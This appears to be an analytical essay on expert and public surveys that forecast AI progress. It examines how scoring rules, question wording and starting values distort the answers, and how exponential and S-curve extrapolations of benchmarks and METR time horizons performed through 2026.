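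The method did well in the experiment. The group that tried to match the superforecasters had a median error of −0.52, almost the same as the group with prizes for accuracy. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, it did slightly worse than the group with prizes but better than the unscored group. However, participants could look up past temperatures and oil prices, and they knew they were trying to match people with excellent records. People answering a question about AI in 2040 may have neither comparable data nor forecasters with such records to match.

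*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy scores for subjects such as long-range scenarios. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) also included peer forecasts in its survey about computers capable of subjective experience, a subject on which people may still disagree about the truth even after the event.

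LEAP has several questions about what its own panel will say in future. In the first survey, panelists described the main weaknesses of current AI systems in their own words. The organisers turned the answers into a list of weaknesses, such as shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the next survey, they asked what percentage of the panel would call each one a serious limitation at the end of 2030. The organisers can score these forecasts by counting the panel's votes, although nobody can measure shallow reasoning directly.

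### When a share of votes became a probability

One question of this type caused trouble. In its first survey LEAP presented three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not people were using it that way. The descriptions cover many abilities, including these:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
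| Novels | Need heavy rewriting by people | Good enough for a mainstream publisher after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do the same in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and also fix the plumbing |

In December 2030, the organisers will ask the panel which scenario fits best. In 2025, respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one. On average, experts predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

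In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues presented these figures as probabilities, giving the average expert's view as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario. But a share of votes is not a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election.

The size of the difference depends on what a respondent thinks of the panel. Suppose that Ben gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, he expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, he still expects 20% to choose it, because some people will be easily impressed. LEAP scores this kind of answer by squared error, so Ben's best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities:

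0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% = 36.1%

He should answer 36%, although he doesn't expect that share in either case. If LEAP scored answers by absolute error instead, his best answer would be the median, which is 20% because he sees a 77% chance of exactly that share. If the organisers had asked how likely "rapid" was to get the most votes, he should have answered 23%, since he expects it to win only if rapid progress happens. The same beliefs therefore lead to answers of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

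It is just as hard to work backwards from a forecaster's answer to the probability they give rapid progress. An answer of 23% would imply a probability of only about 4% if the forecaster shared Ben's view of the panel, 23% if they expected the whole panel to judge correctly, and 38% if they thought that only 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress and that nobody would see it where it wasn't.

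Few respondents probably made such calculations. The question is more than three pages long, nearly all of it about the scenarios, and some people probably just gave their own probability for each scenario. At least one superforecaster later admitted doing this.

After critics pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its online announcement. The institute now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but the 23% remains hard to interpret because it is unclear which question the respondents thought they were answering.

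Ezra Karger defended the format, saying that without the panel's vote, he and his colleagues would have no agreed outcome in 2030 and could not reward accuracy. He gave the example of a panelist, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob's own view is of little use, but he may still be able to predict his colleagues' answers, and the organisers can check whether he was right. Karger added that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's results, because several pieces of evidence support each of its main findings.

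That last point is fair, since the other questions in the survey don't depend on this one. The example of Bob is less convincing. An answer of 50% could come from someone who sees an even chance of rapid progress and expects the panel to recognise it unanimously. It could also come from someone who is sure that progress will be slow but thinks half the panel will get it wrong. The organisers can score the answer in either case, but they can't tell from it which view the person holds.

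One critic suggested splitting the question into three parts. Respondents would first give their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress, which nobody would score. They would then say how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice. Finally, they would say what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really was rapid, and likewise for the other two scenarios. The second part can clearly be scored. The critic thought the third could be too, but the organisers would have to know which scenario had really come about, and they planned the vote because people may disagree about that. The third part would still help readers interpret the other answers.

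Karger and colleagues came closer to this proposal in their 2026 survey on the economic effects of AI. They used the same three scenarios but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. Economists gave rapid progress 14% on average, which is a real probability, though still one about a panel's verdict. The institute's online summary leaves out the panel and gives the chance that a scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030". The two probabilities are the same only if respondents trust the panel to judge correctly.

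Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, robots do household chores in some homes, and AI writes three-minute songs that listeners rate as highly as major-label releases. The critics argued that someone who expects much less has no option to choose, and that calling this scenario "slow" implies that nobody should expect less. LEAP's organisers replied that respondents only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. They had tried a version that described what AI could already do, but a longer question would have put more strain on respondents. They also reported the opposite complaint from some people, who thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

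## How wording changes the answer

People can give very different answers to the same question when it is worded differently. The best evidence comes from surveys that randomly assigned each respondent one version of a question. The groups should then hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

ESPAI's organisers ask about every milestone in two forms. Half the respondents get fixed-probabilities questions, such as how many years it will take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half get fixed-years questions, such as how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues kept each person to one form throughout the survey to minimise confusion. The form shouldn't affect the answers of someone with settled beliefs. If she thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years,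 she should answer "20 years" in one form and "50%" in the other.

The form of the question made a large difference in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that respondents asked for dates put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. These dates come from averaging curves fitted to each person's three answers, but the curves did not create the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the medians of the raw answers, which also differ. Respondents asked for dates gave a median of 20 years for an even chance. Those asked for probabilities gave a median of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

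The near-term answers also differ by a factor of two. Respondents asked for dates gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 10% for the next 10 years. A government that prepares for one-in-ten chances would have until 2028 by the first estimate and until 2033 by the second.

The answers about single jobs are just as hard to reconcile. Among respondents asked how likely AI was to be able to do a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the median answer was 50%, so about half gave at least an even chance. Other respondents were asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%. If the wording made no difference, about half of them should have named 2043 or earlier, but Adamczewski's figures imply that about 85% did.

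The pattern goes back to the first ESPAI in 2016, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* After allowing for region, gender, citations and seniority, their estimates imply that people asked for dates expected HLMI about 29% sooner than people asked for probabilities, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 49%. The difference by place of study was larger, as respondents who had studied in North America put HLMI nearly three times as far away as those who had studied in Asia. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect of wording among people with no special knowledge of AI, who answered trial versions of the questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay.

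One later survey did not find the effect. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. They too split respondents between the two forms of the question, and the fitted forecasts did not differ significantly. The researchers' long-range forecasts still showed a trace of the usual pattern. Those giving probabilities had a median of 70% for 2100, while those naming dates thought the chance would reach 90% by then.

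Nobody knows what causes the effect, but the design of that survey may help explain it. People who had to name dates could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts too early. On average, the researchers gave a 29% chance that AI would never have such experiences. Someone who believes that cannot truthfully name a date by which the chance will reach 90%, but if asked about the chance by 2100, they can answer 60%, for example. In the 2023 ESPAI, some people seem to have got round the problem by entering enormous numbers, since the mean answer for the time until HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years.

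But this can't account for the gap at 10%, a probability that most respondents expected HLMI to reach fairly soon. A simpler explanation may be that many people have only a vague feeling, such as "unlikely, but it could happen fairly soon", and turn it into whatever kind of number the form requires. "Five years" is a natural way to say "fairly soon", and "10%" to say "unlikely", whether the question is about the next 5 years or the next 10. Organisers could test this by asking some people about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 10, 20 and 40. If the two groups gave different probabilities for 10 years, the list of years would be influencing their answers.

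Researchers also don't know which form gives more accurate forecasts. Earlier surveys about human-level AI mostly asked for dates, while psychologists who study forecasting usually ask for probabilities. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in either tradition, so they averaged the results from the two forms. Nobody can score the HLMI forecasts yet. The survey's nearer milestones could provide a test, but results from a single period would be weak evidence. If AI advances faster than most people expected, the form that produces earlier dates will look more accurate on nearly every milestone, and if progress is slow it will look less accurate. A fair test needs questions from fields where progress was slow as well as fields where it was fast.

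### Every task or every occupation

The wording of the event has an even larger effect. ESPAI's organisers randomly assign each respondent one of two descriptions of AI that can do everything people do for work. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires that people could build machines that meet the same standard for every occupation.

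The definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

The dates are far apart and in the wrong order. In *Some survey results!* (2017), Grace, ESPAI's lead researcher, points out that FAOL should come first. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, since an occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks. But some tasks belong to no occupation, so machines could take over every occupation before they can do every task.

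The medians of the answers people typed in 2023 show how the two wording effects combine:

| | 10% likely in | 50% likely in | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 20 years | 10% | 30% |
| FAOL | 40 years | 70 years | 0% | 2% |

Depending on the version, the survey supports either a 10% chance of complete automation within five years or no chance at all within ten.

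The 2116 date is also less reliable than it looks. Respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median even for 50 years was only 10%. To estimate when such a respondent would give a 50% chance, the analysts have to extend a curve far beyond the years the respondent was asked about. The curve also has to reach 100% eventually, even for someone who thinks full automation will never happen. The FAOL forecast has changed more between surveys than the HLMI forecast. It moved from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and then 2116, while the HLMI forecast moved from 2061 to 2060 and then 2047.

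Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The two sets of questions differ in several ways besides the words "task" and "occupation". For example, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents in the other group would have given later dates if they expected a war or some other disaster to hold back research. But this could explain the whole gap only if they thought such a disaster almost certain. The median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI, assuming no disruption, and 2% for FAOL, without that assumption. If the questions were otherwise equivalent, both figures could be right only if the chance of avoiding a major disruption for 20 years was at most 2 ÷ 30, or about 7%. Few AI researchers can be that pessimistic. A former AI Impacts employee, who discusses the possible causes in *high level machine intelligence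 and full automation of labor*, also doubts that most respondents read closely enough to notice the condition.

The questions asked before FAOL are a more plausible cause. Respondents first estimated when AI would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated when that would happen. Someone who has just answered 80 years for judges would contradict themselves by answering 20 years for all occupations. The HLMI group didn't have to think of the hardest case, so they may have pictured typical tasks. Grace summarized the 2016 results by saying that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. However, the 2016 survey did not ask anyone about all occupations without the earlier questions, so it can't show how much of the change those questions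 caused.

Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than the organisers intended. Grace meant the word to cover anything a person might do, including a whole job. But many people think of a task as something short and well specified, like translating a page, while a job also involves vague responsibilities and dealing with whatever comes up. The former employee thinks this narrower reading is the most likely explanation. Some respondents may also have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. If that alone explained the different answers, they would be expecting robots to need more than 50 years to catch up with AI's mental abilities, even with that AI helping to design them.

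Finally, "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, so some respondents may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction. Grace and colleagues got that impression when they tested the questions. But a delay of a few decades would be easier to believe than one of 69 years, which would mean that employers kept paying people for most of a lifetime to do work that machines could do better for less money.

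The lead-in questions and the meaning of "task" together seem the best explanation, but nobody has tested them separately. ESPAI also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that pace forward gives a third estimate, with a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't settle which date is better, because each response covers only one research area, and a forecast for all areas depends on the slowest.

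Other changes of wording in the same survey made little difference. Grace and colleagues used three versions of a question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more was 47%, 51% or 41%, depending on the version. Half the respondents saw a definition of AI safety research that included biased AI systems as an extra example, and this did not affect how much priority they thought the research should have. Organisers can't tell in advance which changes will matter, and few people would have guessed that asking about occupations instead of tasks would shift a forecast by 69 years.

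### Percentages or "1 in X"

The largest known wording effect comes from a survey about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT, the 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Answering in percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and 2% that AI would cause its extinction by then. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are lower by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

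The follow-up changed the response scale and also gave people ten examples of probabilities, so it can't show the effect of the scale alone. The examples ranged from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to the chance that a random newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). They showed anyone who thought extinction was less likely than death by lightning roughly what number to write. The same people also answered both surveys, one after the other, so something other than the new format could have affected the second set of answers. A better experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without the examples.

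Both parts of the change could matter. People rarely see percentages below 1%, and someone who wants to say "almost impossible" may write 1% because it is the smallest familiar number. But *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people reading "1 in X" figures may take the larger denominator for the larger risk, and so think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who makes that mistake will write a bigger X to express more concern. The paper advises giving the same figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by showing respondents their answer in another form ("2% means 1 in 50") and letting them change it.

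Most questions about AI progress leave less room for such an effect. If the median respondent gives a 30% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, a fall by a factor of 600,000 would take it to 0.00005%. Probably few people who answer 30% would also accept that figure. The danger is greater for events that most people consider very unlikely, such as the complete automation of AI research by next year. The median answer for FAOL within 10 years was 0%, but a respondent who types 0 may mean 1 in 300 or 1 in a billion. That difference matters to a government deciding whether to prepare.

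Experts may also be harder to sway than the graduates. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' knowledge of the subject and training with numbers could make them less sensitive to wording. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher chances of disaster, whereas one would expect lower chances if practice with small probabilities reduced estimates. This argument is indirect because the comparison covered only the public. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave their headline estimates as percentages.

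### What respondents see before they answer

The starting value shown beside a question can also affect the answer. In LEAP's question on work hours, panellists saw a starting value of 2%, which Murphy and colleagues have since revised to 4.1%. Because all the panellists saw the same figure, there is no comparison group to show how much the error affected their answers.

How much the wrong starting value affected the median forecast of 18% for 2030 depends on how people reached that forecast. Some may have expected AI-assisted work to grow ninefold, which would have given 37% from the correct starting value of 4.1%. Others may have expected a rise of 16 percentage points, which would have given about 20%. Those who thought directly about what work will look like in 2030 would have answered 18% whatever the starting value.

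The revision also weakens Murphy and colleagues' argument that even low forecasts imply a large change. The median expert's 25% quantile was 9%, which they describe as more than four times the starting value that panellists saw. But 9% is only a little more than double 4.1%, and about a third higher than 6.6%, the top of the revised range. The revision does not affect the 9% forecast itself.

Leaving out starting values would not solve the problem, because people would supply their own and some would be badly wrong about the present. Organisers can learn more by showing a value to a random half of the respondents and asking the other half to estimate the current level before they forecast. If a source gives a range, organisers can show that instead of a single value. Examples and descriptions can influence people in the same way as numbers, and critics suspected that the three scenarios in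 LEAP's question on general progress did. Replying to one critic in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a co-author of the LEAP report wrote that the panel was adding tests of framing and of the way it collects answers.

### Testing the wording

Organisers can find many misunderstandings before the survey starts by running think-aloud tests, in which a few people from the target group say what they are thinking as they answer. For the ESPAI questions, organisers could listen for which tasks people picture, whether they include physical work, and whether they forget the instruction to ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues used a similar method when they developed the 2016 questions through interviews with machine learning researchers. Ten or fifteen sessions are too few to measure how common a misunderstanding is, but they can help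 organisers decide which versions of a question are worth comparing.

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in the noun, the condition about disruption and the lead-in questions, so the cause of the gap between their answers is still unknown. The next step is to change one feature at a time and assign the versions at random. Three features with two settings each make eight versions. If the 2,488 people who answered either question in 2023 had been split evenly among them, each version would have had about 311 respondents, enough to detect a difference far smaller than 69 years.

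Suppose a panel of 300 experts forecasts a percentage, with half of them seeing each version of the question. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The test would detect a large effect of the starting value on work hours but could miss a modest one, so a panel this small should test only its most important questions.

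Organisers can also ask some people both versions, as the former AI Impacts employee suggests for HLMI and FAOL. If people give the same date for both, they probably see the two events as equivalent, and the wording explains the gap between the groups. If they give different dates and can explain why, the questions mean different things to them. The order should be random, because people will try to make their second answer fit their first.

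The results should then include the answers to every version and the number of people who saw each one. ESPAI's headline date of 2047 combines two forms of the HLMI question, one that gave 2040 and one that gave 2057, and readers can't see that difference from the headline date alone. Separate figures also make surveys easier to compare. Müller and Bostrom asked for dates, so the fair comparison is with the ESPAI respondents who also named dates.

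Readers may hear about only one version even when a survey publishes both. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that mention its dates for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. He would rather merge the two into a single headline curve, but that would hide the disagreement between them unless the separate results appeared beside it.

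Changes over time are easier to trust than the dates themselves, provided that the wording stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, which is less than the 17-year gap between the two forms of the question. The shift was still real. It was statistically significant among respondents who named dates, and even the later of the two 2023 forecasts (34 years away) was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast (37 years away). Organisers who find a better wording should therefore keep giving the old one to some respondents for at least one more round, so that readers can tell whether a shift comes from changed opinions or from the new wording.

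## How respondents arrive at their numbers

Few respondents probably have a number ready when they open a survey, which may be one reason wording influences their answers so much. The median LEAP expert spends about eight minutes on each question, including reading it. The panelists' written rationales give some idea of how they use that time. Murphy and colleagues collected more than 460,000 words of rationales from experts in the first three surveys. The experts' rationales averaged 92 words, and a quarter of them had more than 100, compared with nearly half of the superforecasters' rationales.

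### The reasons people give

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. A few dozen explained their answers, and Epoch AI compared the reasons behind high and low forecasts of benchmark scores. Several of these reasons concern "reasoning" models, which companies train to work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Benchmark | Reasons for high forecasts | Reasons for low forecasts |
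|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | Companies will train for such tasks, which suit reasoning models and give fast feedback | Little explanation, such as "this was a naive guess" |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | The tasks suit reasoning models, companies compete on this test, and scores climb fast in the middle of an S-curve | Some people started from an outdated score |
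| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | The obstacles are engineering problems that more work will solve | The tasks need skill with images, a weak point of language models |

People who gave high forecasts based them largely on how hard they expected companies to work to raise the scores. On RE-Bench, people whose forecasts were near the middle tended to assume that past rates of improvement would continue, though they disagreed about what those rates were.

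Some respondents who forecast low scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, ignored the existing trend and wrote only that the problems were hard. That doesn't explain why they chose one score and not another. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also help criminals. These respondents were predicting what companies would disclose, and someone could make that prediction and still expect the models to improve quickly.

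Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher near-term benchmark scores than those who expected it later. One belief doesn't imply the other, since a person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that benchmarks are a poor measure of the ability to do every job.

When respondents forecast real-world use, they consider bottlenecks. Dan Mayland, for example, gave a low forecast for driverless cars because of local regulations. For AI research, by contrast, some experts argue that AI will speed up its own development until capabilities explode. The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP's fourth survey around that possibility.

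Another approach starts from computing power and the money that pays for it. Sarma and colleagues describe how research groups track both the computing power used in training and how efficiently it produces capability. If each year companies triple the computing power they use and better methods triple what each unit achieves, effective computing power grows ninefold a year. A respondent who expects investors to lose patience will expect slower growth.

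The hard step is turning computing power into a forecast of what AI can do. "Scaling laws", formulas that relate computing power to performance, have held as computing power grew by several orders of magnitude. But they are best at predicting pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which uses loss in its own research.

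Some respondents guess. AI Digest asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a low round number such as 1% or 2%. Even a careful rationale may have been written afterwards to defend a number that felt right. Hundreds of respondents gave no reasons, so nobody knows how they arrived at their numbers.

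### Exponential growth and S-curves

To extend a trend, a forecaster assumes that a quantity will go on changing as it has in the past. If it keeps doubling, its growth is exponential:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the level today, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. If AI can do two-hour tasks today and the doubling time is six months, it will do eight-hour tasks in a year. This growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to extend.

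A test score can't keep doubling, because it can't pass 100%. Forecasters often expect it to follow an S-curve instead:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is when the score is halfway to the ceiling. Long before m, the curve is almost exponential. At m, the inflection point, growth begins to slow.

Under this formula, the ratio of the points already gained to the points still missing, S/(L − S), grows by the same factor every year. In the earlier example, the best AI system solved 40 of 100 programming problems. Suppose that the best system a year before solved 20. The ratio has then risen from 20/80 to 40/60, a factor of 2.67. At that rate, the score would be 64 after one more year and 83 after two. Exponential growth would give 80 and then 160, which is impossible with only 100 problems.

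If 10 of the 100 problems are faulty, the true ceiling is 90, and the S-curve gives 62 for next year and 78 for the year after. The ceiling makes little difference to the first forecast and more to the second. Some respondents forget about the ceiling. The maximum scores for the seven RE-Bench tasks average about 1.82, yet a few people forecast a higher score.

Time horizons have no obvious ceiling, so forecasters who fit an S-curve to them have to estimate the ceiling from the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), using METR's results for 15 leading models. Their curve had its inflection point in June 2025, which would mean growth was already slowing. The curve fitted the past results better than METR's exponential curve, though they concede that the comparison isn't rigorous.

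An S-curve levels off at twice the height it has reached at its inflection point. GPT-5 was released two months after that point on the fitted curve, and METR estimated its horizon, the length of task it completes with 50% success, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve therefore implied a ceiling below about five hours. Within two weeks METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an uncertainty range starting at 5.3 hours. Ge and colleagues had fitted the curve to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to predict progress. A second version of their model put the inflection point for reasoning abilities in June 2026.

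METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why S-curve fits go wrong. The left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so while growth shows no sign of slowing, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a problem both for forecasters who expect a plateau and for those who expect growth to continue, because the same data can't rule out a slowdown next year.

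Forecasters can choose between curves more reliably by fitting them to earlier results and checking which best predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve this way on four measures of progress, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For three measures, including ECI and time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for all others. (Time horizons were on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady doubling.) Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that bend upwards predicted the results nearly as well, and they lead to very different forecasts a few years out.

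### The starting point and the period

Two people can use the same formula and still disagree because they start from different values. The AI Digest survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 and supplied a starting value of $4.7 billion. Many respondents wrote that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the supplied value gives $14.1 billion, close to the median answer of $16 billion. But the OpenAI figure included in that value was four months old. Tripling the current total of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, so the growth rate contributed more to the error than the starting value did.

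A striking new result can also change the starting point for forecasts. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, respondents who answered before the announcement gave forecasts for that benchmark that were too low, while those who answered afterwards gave forecasts that were slightly too high.

A forecaster's estimate of the growth rate depends on the period they choose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, that rate implied a horizon of 16 hours a year later. A forecaster who looked only at the latest models and saw a doubling every four months would have expected 40 hours.

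In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, recounts that she started from the long-run trend and raised her forecast in case growth had sped up. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks.

The level of the trend is less certain than its slope. METR assigns each task a length, usually the average time of the people who completed it, and ignores those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less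 than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the estimated date when AI will reach eight-hour tasks by about eight months.

Exponential extrapolation also treats every doubling of task length as an equal step. But the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling. This may have made progress look fast while models were moving from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, but it can't explain fast growth beyond 30 minutes.

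### A forecast that seems to contradict itself

Two questions in LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 let readers check whether panelists were extending a trend. Panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, with a starting value of 1.5 hours, and when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute published the median answers.

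The experts' increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.18 doublings. The survey opened on 20 April, about 8.4 months before the end of the year, so the doubling time is 8.4 ÷ 1.18, or 7.1 months. At that rate, going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.23 doublings, or about nine months.

| | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 8 hours at that pace | Median date for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
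| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 |

The doubling time would have to lengthen in January 2027 from 7 months to almost three years to fit both expert medians. It would have to lengthen to about 15 months to fit the superforecasters' medians, and to more than seven years to fit the public's.

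Medians alone can't explain this. If all panelists expected steady doubling, each at their own rate, those with the highest forecasts for 2026 would also name the earliest dates for reaching eight hours. The same person would be in the middle on both questions, and the experts' median date would be September 2027. At least some panelists must have expected growth to slow or answered the two questions separately.

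Expecting a slowdown can be reasonable. A panelist might be confident about 2026 but see a 45% chance that the trend will last through 2027 and a 55% chance that it will stall for years. She could then honestly answer 3.4 hours to the first question and 2030 to the second. Still, it would be odd for all three groups to expect such a sharp change just after the survey's first deadline.

The wording of the questions may have encouraged different methods. A starting value and a deadline eight months away encourage people to extend the trend, while a question about when something will happen encourages them to think of obstacles. The second question may also have sounded harder, because a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours will do worse than 80% on longer tasks. Anyone who took "eight hours or more" literally would therefore have named a later date. Without the individual answers, I can't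 put much weight on this reading, but the institute could check it by comparing each panelist's two forecasts and rationales.

Results soon exceeded the lower forecasts. In May, METR's result for the Mythos preview was already 3 hours 6 minutes. At the median expert's pace, AI would have reached that level around the start of December. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from May on, it would be about 6.7 hours by the end of the year.

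The measure's current value is less clear. Mythos was the last model on METR's original chart, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November METR published new results from a set of longer tasks, under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

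Faisal does not give the success rate. If the 40-hour week refers to 50% success, it would correspond to roughly eight hours at 80%, because the original paper found 80% horizons to be about five times shorter. The median expert expected that level in 2030. The comparison with the series that panelists were forecasting is only approximate because the tasks are new.

### Whether the trends held in 2026

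Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several trends, since extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and differences between trends are a sign of uncertainty. The trends differed in late 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising about twice as fast since 2024 as before. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above both the previous high of 169 and the earlier trend, but one high score is not enough to establish a new trend.

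The change is clearer within Anthropic. METR used a version of the index for Anthropic's models and estimated that their progress had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought that AI's help with research had probably caused much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's may simply have had the same speed-up a year later.

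The two explanations lead to different forecasts. The line may keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development, but it should stay straight at its new slope if Anthropic has adopted a method that OpenAI already had. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

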